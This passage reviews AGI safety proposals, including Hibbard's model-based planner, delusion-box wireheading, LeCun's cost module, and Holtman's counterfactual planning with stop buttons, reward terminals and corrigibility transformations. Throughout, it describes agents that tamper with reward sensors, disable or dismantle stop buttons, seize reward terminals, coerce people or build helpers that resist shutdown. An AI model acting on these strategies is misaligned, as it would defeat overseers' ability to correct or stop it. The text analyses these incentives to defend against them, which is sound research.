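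The method resembles Hibbard's. It looks for the shortest description of a large and varied body of data, measuring length in a language people understand, such as Python. Ruthenis expects this description to have a clear hierarchy, because repeating information would make it longer. Python may be a poor language for describing the world, in which case the shortest description would first use Python to define a better one. Using a neural network to do that would make the description longer, since every weight adds to the length. People could therefore follow the definitions from Python onwards, one simple step at a time.

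Earlier attempts to learn by searching through symbolic programs mostly failed. Ruthenis requires only that the result be symbolic and leaves open how to find it, so the process that builds the model could still develop dangerous goals, as Ruthenis acknowledges. But people could inspect the finished model. They should at least notice Christiano's strategic program, because its simulation of an unrelated universe would look nothing like ordinary physics.

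Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed, but says there is no formal method yet for recognising a known object in unfamiliar data, and hardly any theory of how to divide raw data into suitable samples. Ruthenis optimistically estimates that the remaining work will take three to five years, and offers $5 to $100 to anyone who finds an important flaw in the agenda.

One commenter on the post argued that there are endless facts to learn, even about wrinkled shirts, and that only an agent that wants something can decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis answered that people could make that choice by selecting the data. Another commenter thought the plan required a revolution in *program induction*, the study of how to infer programs from data, and called the plan's goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map". A third cited a theorem by Shane Legg that more powerful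 predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also too complex to hold in one's head, yet people find what they need in it.

A critic objected that a model of the world has to include the agents who shape it, and that some of them might suspect they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. Ruthenis suggested leaving agents out of the data and modelling only physics or biology, which might be enough for medical research. The critic doubted that this was possible, because agents have affected almost everything people observe. Leaving agents out would also make the model useless to Hibbard's planner, which needs to question simulated people.

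## The second stage: what the planner is told to maximise

The first stage, if it succeeds, produces an accurate world model that includes people, but it doesn't give the planner anything to maximise. The designers still have to choose a utility function. A finished model gives them more options, because they can assign utility to events in the modelled world and not just to the agent's sensor inputs.

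### The delusion box

In the 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau showed what can go wrong when an agent's utility depends only on its observations. They imagined a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent sends the box a small program that can replace any observation with another. The box represents any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

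A reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence. For an agent that earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is two-thirds.

An agent whose utility is 1 once its observations show that it has reached a goal will fake those observations when that is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations will feed itself a predictable sequence. Of the four types of agent that Ring and Orseau examined, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box.

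An agent that feeds itself false readings could still be dangerous to everyone else. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. They argue, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already receives the maximum reward, so all it can do is keep that reward coming. It can falsify the reward alone and leave its other observations intact. Such an agent would have as much reason as the pi machine to cut the wire to its off switch.

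### Utility defined on the model's states

In his reply, Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his mental picture of them and not from anything he can see. A *model-based utility function* works in a similar way:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here q is the learned world model, z is a possible sequence of its internal states, and P(z | h, q) is the probability of that sequence given the history h and the model. The function u_q assigns a utility to each sequence. The agent can't observe which sequence is correct, so it averages their utilities, weighted by probability.

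One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to a betting game with a coin. Somebody tosses the coin every fourth step and leaves it alone in between. The agent watches through a camera and, at each step, bets on which side will be up at the next step. It can also override the camera and choose what it sees.

| Utility is 1 when the bet matches | Camera left alone | Camera overridden |
|---|---|---|
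| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The coin in the world model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that watches the coin is certain to win three bets out of four and wins the fourth half the time, an average of 0.875. If its utility depends on the observation, it does better by overriding the camera to show whatever it bet on. Overriding the camera doesn't help if its utility depends on the modelled coin, because in its learned model the overridden picture no longer comes from the coin. The agent therefore predicts that it would be guessing and would win only half its bets.

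This only works if the history includes actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't tell a real picture from one it had chosen. Hibbard argues that such agents generally gain utility by knowing the state of the world more precisely, so they have a reason to keep observing it. But he notes that in a world without randomness, an agent that has learned the rules can work out the state without looking, so it puts no value on further observations. He doesn't think this exception matters for our universe, which he takes to be random. He also acknowledges that he has given examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

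Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent gains nothing by tampering with its reward sensor if its utility depends only on the state of the rest of the world, which they call the *inner state*. For example, a chess program with a utility of 1 for winning positions and −1 for losing ones would gain nothing by falsifying the reported result.

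Sensors are part of the world, so a good world model includes them. Designers could define utility as the number on the modelled reward sensor. This function depends on the state of the model, yet it gives the highest utility to any state in which the sensor is stuck at 1. Everitt and Hutter therefore conclude that defining utility on states doesn't guarantee that an agent won't delude itself. The utility function must also ignore the sensor's condition, or nearly so. If that condition changes utility by at most a small amount ε, it can change the value of a plan by at most about ε. That limit on utility is hard to check in a neural network, where designers may not know which numbers represent the sensor.

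An agent that learns its utility function while acting can cheat in another way. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess program that is unsure which of two utility functions is right. Losing is worth −1 under the first, which has a probability of 2/3, and +1 under the second, which has a probability of 1/3. Losing is therefore worth −1/3 on average, so the program should prefer a neutral result, which is worth 0 under both. But suppose it loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 for losing is consistent only with the second function, so the program becomes certain that losing is good and values the plan at 1.

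The proposed remedy is to forbid actions that would make the expected rewards differ from what the candidate utility functions predict. Losing is then worth −1/3 again. In a toy experiment with 20 states, an agent that maximised reward always tampered with its sensor. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only untampered states.

Hibbard's two-stage design has a simpler protection against tampering. The model learner collects the evidence about people's values before the planner exists, so the planner can't alter that evidence, at least until the system starts to relearn.

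### Asking simulated people

Designers could still choose a bad utility function. Hibbard proposes to get a good one from the people in the world model, in these steps:

1. The designers list everyone alive when they create the planner.
2. The planner uses the world model to generate a possible future.
3. It runs two copies of the model, one in the present and one in that future, and connects them. A simulated person from the present explores the future for a short time, steering the view and listening to the sounds.
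4. The person rates the future from 0 to 1. Since the model involves chance, the planner averages the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.
5. The planner passes each person's rating through a curve f, explained below, and averages the results over everyone on the list.
6. Several sequences of model states may fit the same history, so it averages over those too, as in the formula for u(h).

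For N people on the list, the score of one modelled future is

u = (1/N) · Σ_d f(rating of person d)

The simulated people can judge a vast number of futures one by one, including many that a real person writing down their values would never think of. The planner communicates with them through the same words and images that the surrogate agents used in the first stage, so nobody has to find the part of the program that represents a person's values. Parents or guardians answer on behalf of children.

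The software that displays the future has to be fair, though. In Hibbard's book, the planner supplies this software. Designers would have to fix it in advance, because otherwise the planner could adjust the display to get better ratings, which would amount to another delusion box.

The curve f gives more weight to improvements for people who are badly off. Hibbard requires only that f keep rising, but more and more slowly. One such curve is f(x) = log2(1 + x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.126 to their term in the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.078.

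Hibbard also considered a stricter rule, based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, that scores a future by the lowest rating anyone gives it. He thought it unrealistic to help only the least contented. The rule also fails if one person rates every future 0.05 and everyone else always gives higher ratings, because every future then gets the same score and the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

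The curve gives minorities some protection, but not much. Suppose nine people in ten rate a plan 0.8 and the tenth rates it 0.1, while everyone rates the alternative 0.7. With the logarithmic curve, the first plan scores 0.777 and the second 0.766, so the planner chooses the first plan at the minority's expense. A more sharply bent curve would reverse the choice, and Hibbard leaves open how sharp it should be. He admits that trusting the collective judgement of all humans carries risks, and points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

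There is also no rigorous way to compare one person's 0.7 with another's. Hibbard treats the common scale as a form of "one person, one vote". Someone who gives every future the same rating has no influence, and someone who stays between 0.4 and 0.6 has less influence than someone who uses the whole scale. Whoever compiles the list also decides who gets a vote. Hibbard's key question is whether the utility function is democratic or serves only a few people.

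### Why present people do the rating

Hibbard rejects the simpler version he starts with, which scores each future by how satisfied its simulated people say they are. Under that version, the planner could raise its score by changing the people.

In a world of two people, scored with the logarithmic curve, suppose one plan cures an illness and the people rate the result 0.6 and 0.9. That plan scores (0.68 + 0.93)/2, or about 0.80. Another plan operates on their brains so that they are delighted with everything. If the altered people do the rating, they both answer 1, and the plan scores 1.0. If their present selves explore that future and both rate it 0.1, the plan scores about 0.14, and the planner chooses the cure.

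The remedy works because the planner can't change the raters. Their opinions come from the model's account of the present, which no future action affects.

The list of people is fixed for a similar reason. Suppose the planner could create eight new people who rate everything 1, and their ratings counted. The average would rise from 0.80 to 0.96, although neither of the two original people would be better off. With a fixed list, creating new people raises the average only if the people already on the list like the result.

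Removing people from the average is as risky as adding them. If three people rate a future 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their average without the curve is 0.67. If the third person died and the planner dropped them from the list, the average would rise to 0.9, so the planner could score higher by letting dissatisfied people die. Hibbard's book extends the design to use ratings from later dates, and in that version he keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0. The average in this example would then fall to 0.6.

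If both the raters and the list are fixed, people born later count only as far as those alive today care about them, and present opinions decide everything, including opinions that people would later regret. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wants the planner to update the utility function from time to time, but updating it creates other problems once the agent acts and relearns.

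### Does a low rating rule out extinction?

Hibbard argues that no unintended instrumental action by the planner will cause human extinction. He reasons that every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the utility function does too, and the planner acts to raise its utility. He concludes the same about actions that a large majority of people abhor.

The argument does work against plans that are sure to kill everyone. The pi machine's utility function ignored whether anyone was alive, whereas Hibbard's planner would rate almost any alternative above a world without people. But the planner maximises *expected* utility, so a low rating for extinction doesn't stop it from choosing a plan that risks it.

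Suppose the average score, after applying the curve, is 0.65. A new plan would raise it permanently to 0.70 but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Its expected value at each step is

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.693

This is more than 0.65, so the planner chooses the plan. It would accept any risk of extinction below about 7% for the same improvement, and a risk of almost 35% for a future that everyone rated 1.

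The result depends partly on how long the benefit lasts. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the improvement lasts for only one step, the planner rejects the same 1% risk, because extinction would eliminate the utility of all later steps. A lower γ can make the planner give distant disasters very little weight. With γ at 0.9, extinction 100 steps away has about 1/38,000 of the weight it would have now, so Hibbard recommends a value close to 1. But when the benefits are permanent, as in the example, a high γ makes no difference, because it increases the weight of future gains and losses equally.

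The rating scale is also part of the problem. Extinction can't score below 0, so if the present scores 0.65, extinction can score at most 0.65 lower. To be sure of blocking every 1% risk of extinction, a population would have to rate the present at about 0.99 or higher, which few people would think to do.

Designers could set the ratings with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did in their theory of utility. They would ask each simulated person for the highest chance of extinction, such as one in a million, that they would accept in exchange for the better future, and then choose ratings to match. In Hibbard's procedure, people instead rate a finished future without knowing the odds of getting it. His claim would be more accurate if it said that the planner avoids extinction unless the expected benefits are large enough.

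Hibbard is more cautious about the planner as a whole, because he has no proof that it is safe. One weakness is that the raters see and hear a future but don't live in it. Hibbard thinks an immersive tour would reveal much about people's health, freedom and happiness, and that most raters would at least recognise a catastrophe. Raters seem likely to recognise a ruined city, but less likely to notice that everyone in a society is quietly lonely.

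Hibbard also concedes that human values don't meet the conditions for a utility function. Someone might prefer a village to a city, the city to a farm, and the farm to the village. No three numbers can express that ranking, but the planner will still be given three numbers. He expects such inconsistencies to average out over a large population. Random ones should, but if most people misjudge what a future would be like to live in, the average will contain the same mistake.

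### When the model's concepts are not ours

Designers who write a utility function themselves have to refer to things in the world model, but they don't know in advance what a learned model will contain. Hibbard gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. Its designers could supply Smith's name, address and photographs, and software would search the model for a matching structure. If the software found none, the agent would fail or would have to keep learning until there was a match.

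de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens when an agent replaces its model with a better one. An *ontology* is the set of objects and states that a model uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain atoms at all. The new model predicts better, but the utility function no longer refers to anything in it.

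A utility function defined on observations doesn't have this problem, since the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. But as de Blanc points out, the agent may then manipulate the signal it receives. Defining utility on the world model discourages such manipulation, but the definition may lose its meaning when the model changes, so designers have to choose between the two risks.

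de Blanc proposes to translate the old utility function into the new model. A mapping φ gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

A program looks for the mapping by searching for translations in both directions that make the two models behave as similarly as possible. If it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree on what the agent will observe.

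In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best mapping from ten runs was this:

| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
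| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent's goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four old cells, the same mapping would make the fourth new cell its goal, with the middle cell worth about half as much, and it is harder to say whether the designers would have wanted that.

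de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it needs too much computation for large models. The example is also an easy one, because the two corridors are almost the same and the agent's sensors and movements don't change. A learned model of human society might not resemble anything its designers had in mind.

Hibbard's ratings avoid much of this difficulty. The planner shows a future to a simulated person and gets a numerical rating, so it doesn't have to translate "healthy" or "free" into the model's terms. It also doesn't have to search the program for that person, because it can use the communication channel that the person's surrogate used.

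However, this depends on the simulated person answering as the real one would. The record shows people talking to surrogates about ordinary matters, but never touring a simulated future. The model learner chooses a short program that explains those conversations well, and that program might imitate how people talk without representing what they would think of a radically different world. The planner would still get an answer to every question, but the answers about the futures that matter most would be extrapolations.

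### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, proposes that designers write the objective themselves. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that learns a world model and plans with it. Slides by LeCun (2022) show six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts future states.
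- The *cost* module computes the agent's "discomfort".
- The *actor* looks for the best sequence of actions.
- *Short-term memory* stores states and their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other modules to the task.

A cost is a utility with the sign reversed, so the actor and the cost module together act as the planner. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module can calculate how small changes in its input would affect an objective. An actor can use this information to improve a plan in small steps.

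The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* scores present or predicted states by rules the designers build in, and the *critic* learns to anticipate future intrinsic cost. LeCun, as quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), says the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. The intrinsic cost could include terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, and terms that make the machine "feel good" when it perceives joy in nearby people.

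LeCun argues that such a machine is safe because it pursues only the objectives its designers gave it, which makes it "controllable and steerable". His new company, AMI Labs, aims to build systems that are "controllable and safe", according to a company statement in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion to build world models that predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly.

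Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the safety of the design depends on the intrinsic cost, and that nobody knows how to write a suitable one. A fixed cost function stops the machine from changing its objective, but doesn't help if the objective was wrong from the start. He argues that pain, hunger and curiosity would all give the machine the usual instrumental reasons to escape human control. If hunger is measured by battery level, for example, the machine has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Removing these three terms wouldn't be enough, because many other goals have the same effect.

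The terms meant to make the machine kind may not work either. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how they might work. In his version, people watch videos recorded by the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to reproduce these scores and then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. If the machine strapped people to beds and gave them heroin until they thanked it deliriously, the network might give top scores for joy, company and praise, and detect no pain.

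Hibbard found this flaw in his own 2001 proposal to reward machines for signs of human happiness. His later procedure would handle this case better, because present-day people would tour the ward and presumably rate it close to 0. But it needs a world model whose simulated people can answer questions. Robot planners such as Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC don't have one.

Byrnes adds that the planner makes errors in the cost function worse. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the machine has tried. A planner looking for the lowest cost will tend to find the cases where one of them is wrong. In his example, a machine whose cost function favours videos of happy people finds that certain strange textures get an even lower cost. A planner will tend to find errors in the world model in much the same way.

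Byrnes's objection applies well beyond LeCun's design. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* argues that planners like Hutter's universal agent assume a "utility oracle", a function that can score any simulated future, and that researchers severely underestimate the problem of obtaining one. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet the objection. Byrnes thinks a solution may exist, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. He wants researchers to find that solution before they build the rest of the system.

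LeCun, by contrast, told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the restricted environments in which developers run agents (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He has also argued that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate.

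Hibbard would agree, but a planner can seize resources without any such drive. A better sandbox could limit what the planner does inside it, but AMI's plans include industrial control, robotics and health care, where the planner's actions are meant to affect the outside world.

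## Planning in a deliberately altered model

Hibbard and LeCun both want the planner to work from an accurate world model, and they rely on the planner's objective to make it behave well. When the world model is separate, designers can also alter it after the learner has finished and before the planner starts, so that the planner works from assumptions they know to be false. An agent that stores its knowledge and its goals in the same weights has no separate model to alter. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman builds several safety mechanisms on this kind of alteration.

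### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman defines each agent with a pair of diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. The *learning world* diagram describes the agent's actual surroundings. At each step, the state influences the action, both influence the next state, and a growing record stores what happened. A learning system turns the record into a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

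The *planning world* diagram shows the future that the planner uses in its calculations. It starts from the current state and uses the learned function to predict each next step. Squares mark the planner's decisions and diamonds mark rewards, which a *reward function* assigns at each step. The planner finds the way of acting that earns the most discounted reward in this diagram. The agent then takes the recommended action in the real world and builds a new planning world at the next step.

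A factual planner is an agent whose planning world is as accurate as its learning allows, whereas a *counterfactual planner* uses a planning world that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate. In Holtman's three main examples, the designers change the structure around the learned function, leaving the function itself unchanged.

### A future that ends early

The simplest change is to make the modelled world end after N steps, even though the real agent will keep acting indefinitely. This removes the incentive to take actions whose benefits come only after N steps, such as acquiring new capabilities for later use.

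The pi machine's choice depends on N. With γ at 0.9 and a planning world of three steps, cutting the wire to the off switch is worth 1.71 and computing is worth about 1.79, so the machine computes. With four steps, cutting the wire is worth about 2.44 and computing about 2.09, so it cuts the wire. Designers therefore need to know how soon an unwanted plan could become worth more than the intended one, and a horizon short enough to exclude that plan may also exclude useful projects.

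Holtman sees other advantages in a short horizon. Mistakes in how the reward function values distant events do no immediate harm, and people would have an advantage in any conflict with an agent that can't plan far ahead.

### A stop button with no effect in the model

Holtman's second agent has a stop button. In the learning world, pressing it switches the agent's operating mode from "go" to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. The planning world has no operating mode, so although the planner can still predict that somebody will press the button, it plans as if the agent could carry on acting afterwards.

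Suppose a task is worth 10, there is a 0.3 chance that somebody presses the stop button before the agent finishes, and disabling the button reduces that value by 1. In an accurate model, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. In Holtman's planning world, a press doesn't interrupt the task, so leaving the button alone is worth 10. Disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone, and in the real world people stop the agent 30% of the time.

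This is safer than keeping the button secret, because a capable learner might discover the button and start protecting itself. Holtman's planner can have exact information about where the button is and who is about to press it.

Planning in an altered model also avoids a problem described by a theorem of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates. Under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it predicts without a press to the one it predicts with a press. The planner has no such preference if the press itself makes no difference in the model it plans in.

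In Holtman's design, only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward function, and the button isn't an obstacle there. The real agent just carries out the recommended action. Holtman therefore argues that anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to remove the button because it stands in the way of its goal is confusing the two agents. The argument holds as long as nothing else in the real agent pursues the reward.

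The same agent has two automatic *safety interlocks*, mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. One stops the agent after a fixed running time, in case people can no longer oversee it. The other stops it when the total reward it expects in its planning world exceeds a limit. Holtman treats this total as a measure of power, following Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to achieve intended effects. If the agent in the example suddenly found a way to earn 500 instead of 10, the second interlock could stop it before it took the first step. Both interlocks are missing from the planning world, so the planner has no direct reason to evade them. The power limit would be hard to set, though, since a harmless improvement in the agent's methods also raises the reward it expects.

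### A terminal for revising the reward function

People are unlikely to write a good reward function on the first try. Holtman imagines owners who want to increase human happiness and begin by rewarding the agent for each smiling person. When the agent exploits this, the owners use an input terminal to send a new function that excludes people on smile-inducing drugs.

The terminal is dangerous if the planner has an accurate model of it. Suppose the current reward function counts paperclips, and each step's reward comes from whatever function the terminal holds at that step. The planner can make 10 paperclips, or it can enter a function of its own that returns 10^10000 at every step. Entering the new function has a far higher expected reward, even with a 1% chance of success, so the planner has reason to seize the terminal and remove anyone in its way.

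Holtman's remedy is to redirect the arrows in the planning world so that the function currently in the terminal determines all future rewards. Entering a different function then brings no extra reward, so the planner makes paperclips. The change also removes the agent's incentive to block the owners' updates, because future updates don't affect rewards in the planning world. When the owners send a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world.

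### Other ways to take the button out of the calculation

*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, changes the utility function and leaves the model accurate. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes it, an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. In the example, the reward for shutdown would be 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10. If the reward for shutdown were only 5, disabling the button would still be the better choice, and if it were 20, the agent would try to get somebody to press the button.

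*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proves that changing an agent's beliefs can have the same effect as changing its rewards. An agent that treats an event as impossible behaves just like one that believes in the event but receives a fixed reward whenever it happens. The proof assumes that the agent can't influence the event's probability. An agent that can disable its own stop button violates this assumption, so the size of the reward matters here.

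Holtman had earlier designed a terminal agent with a balancing term in its reward function, and it behaves exactly like the later version. He prefers the later version because people can see in the diagram which influences are missing, whereas the earlier one needed dense proofs. The split therefore makes this kind of protection easier to design and check, but agents without a separate model can also get some of it from indifference. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong used indifference to build variants of popular reinforcement-learning algorithms that don't learn to prevent interruptions.

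Planning with the current reward function is closer to Holtman's terminal agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber and distinguishes two versions. In both, the agent scores all future states with its current reward function. In one version, the agent also takes into account that a new function would change its later actions, so it tries to keep the current one. In the other, the agent plans as if it would follow the current function forever, so it has no reason to resist an update.

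In one example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, but walking past the user corrects it. The agent can also walk onto squares that change the function directly. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that anticipates how a correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores this effect doesn't avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it collects diamonds as intended.

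Holtman's terminal agent ignores the change, because his planning world has no arrows from future terminal signals to future actions. But such an agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues add that their result requires the reward function to have no direct effect on the outside world. If people could see the function, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

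*Path-specific objectives* remove one route by which an action can earn reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers mark as *delicate* a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The planner then scores each action as if the delicate part developed the way it would under some default behaviour.

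One example is a robot that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent plans as if nothing it did could move the person, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

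In the stop-button example, designers could treat a press as delicate and keep its probability at 0.3 whatever the planner does. For the two versions of current-reward planning, suppose a press installs a reward function under which the agent does nothing.

| What the planner calculates with | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 7 | 9 |
| Holtman's planning world | 10 | 9 |
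| Utility indifference, with shutdown worth 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Current reward function, anticipating changed behaviour | 7 | 9 |
| Current reward function, ignoring changed behaviour | 10 | 9 |
| Path-specific objective | 7 | 6 |

### The cost of planning with a false model

An agent that plans as if it will never be stopped won't prepare for being stopped. Suppose it can save its work halfway through, which reduces the total value by 0.5, and the saved work is worth 5 if somebody presses the stop button. With the button intact, saving raises the real expected value from 7 to 8. But in Holtman's planning world, saving lowers the value from 10 to 9.5, so the agent doesn't save. For a robot surgeon or a driverless car, failing to prepare could be much more serious than losing work.

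The path-specific planner would save its work, because its model still includes a 0.3 chance of a press. For the same reason, it would also have an incentive to build a helper that would finish the task after a press. If building the helper reduced the plan's value by 1, the planner would value this plan at 9, more than the 8 it gets from saving its work. Holtman's planner would value building the helper at 9 and not building it at 10, so it wouldn't build one for this purpose.

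False beliefs about people can also cause trouble. In the terminal agent's planning world, people have a terminal that doesn't work. In simulations of Holtman's earlier version, the simulated people physically attacked the agent because they had no other way to correct it. A planner that expects an attack might prepare for one, even though real people could use the terminal instead.

Holtman accepts a trade-off. Deleting every reward from the planning world would make the planner indifferent to everything, but also useless. The designer must remove the unwanted incentive while keeping as much useful behaviour as possible.

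### Nothing protects the button

The altered model removes the incentive to disable the button but provides no incentive to keep it working. If dismantling the button used no resources and yielded parts worth 0.5, dismantling would be worth 10.5 in Holtman's planning world, so the planner would do it. Holtman gives the example of a paperclip maker that uses its input terminal as scrap metal, because the planner assigns value to the metal but none to the terminal's future signal.

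His first answer is to make the terminal's metal not worth taking, by putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. He also suggests fitting the computer that runs the agent with burglar-alarm sensors, setting a large penalty for triggering them, and capping the reward that tampering could bring. If the penalty is 200 times the maximum possible gain, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding detection has an expected penalty of twice that gain. The penalty works only if the planner's model predicts the alarms well.

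Controlling the button could also help a planner indirectly. Holtman describes a paperclip maker that considers threatening to kill people unless they help it. Its model may predict that those people will give in more readily if they can't reach the button. He says overseers should watch for such a move and press the button first. That defence is weak against a planner that plans better than they do. The power limit would help only if the expected reward from coercion were high enough to trigger it.

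### Finding the button in a learned model

In Holtman's design, designers write the outline of the planning world by hand, and the learned function only predicts how the environment changes. The designers leave out the operating mode, so they mostly avoid having to find and delete it inside a neural network, which has no labelled part for the agent being switched off.

The learned function could still restore the agent's incentive to prevent the stop button from being pressed. The agent's computer is part of the world, so the function might contain a model of that computer and use the modelled computer's output, instead of the action the planner is considering, to predict what the agent's machinery will do. A predicted press could then stop the predicted machinery, which would give the planner a reason to prevent the press. Holtman replies that such a function would make bad predictions about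 actions the agent doesn't normally choose, so random exploration and a preference for short explanations should usually rule it out. The safety of the stop button therefore depends partly on the variety of actions in the agent's history, even apart from any accidental errors in the model.

Some of Holtman's other proposals require a readable model. If the model contained a list of physical objects, designers could add an imaginary barrier around the agent's computer, or give the modelled people powerful weapons so that the planner would be less likely to choose plans that involve fighting them. He warns that stronger people in the planning world could make the terminal agent more dangerous.

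Path-specific objectives also need a readable model, since designers must mark the delicate parts and estimate how they would develop by default. Even then, removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. The method slowed the change in those interests with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change.

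### Agents that build other agents

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists requirements that researchers first set out in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, and it must not prevent or cause a press. Any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Researchers call an agent that accepts such corrections *corrigible*.

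Holtman's stop-button agent doesn't meet the requirement about other agents. It would build another agent to earn more reward in its planning world, where a working stop button on the new agent has no value. *Human Control* (2023) identifies the same weakness in utility indifference, since agents that don't prepare for shutdown may build others that resist it. Holtman's power limit counts the combined power of the agent and its helpers, so it might stop the agent before a helper is ready. If the limit takes effect later, it stops only the original agent. Holtman describes the general problem as unsolved.

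*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a partial solution. The method lets an agent refuse updates, including shutdown, without penalty. It then rewards each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In the stop-button example, leaving the button alone and refusing any press would be worth 10, and disabling the button would be worth 9. The agent therefore gets the highest reward, 10 plus the bonus, by leaving the button alone and accepting a press. The agent maximises only the reward for its current action, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later.

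To cover other agents, Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalises it for creating agents that aren't corrigible. The proof assumes that designers already know which actions would create such agents, but identifying those actions is a large part of the original problem.

Hudson argues that Holtman's balancing-term method has trouble when the agent's model includes the agent itself, while this method does not. Both approaches require that the agent lose something by interfering with the button. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage agents from blocking updates when they lose nothing by doing so.

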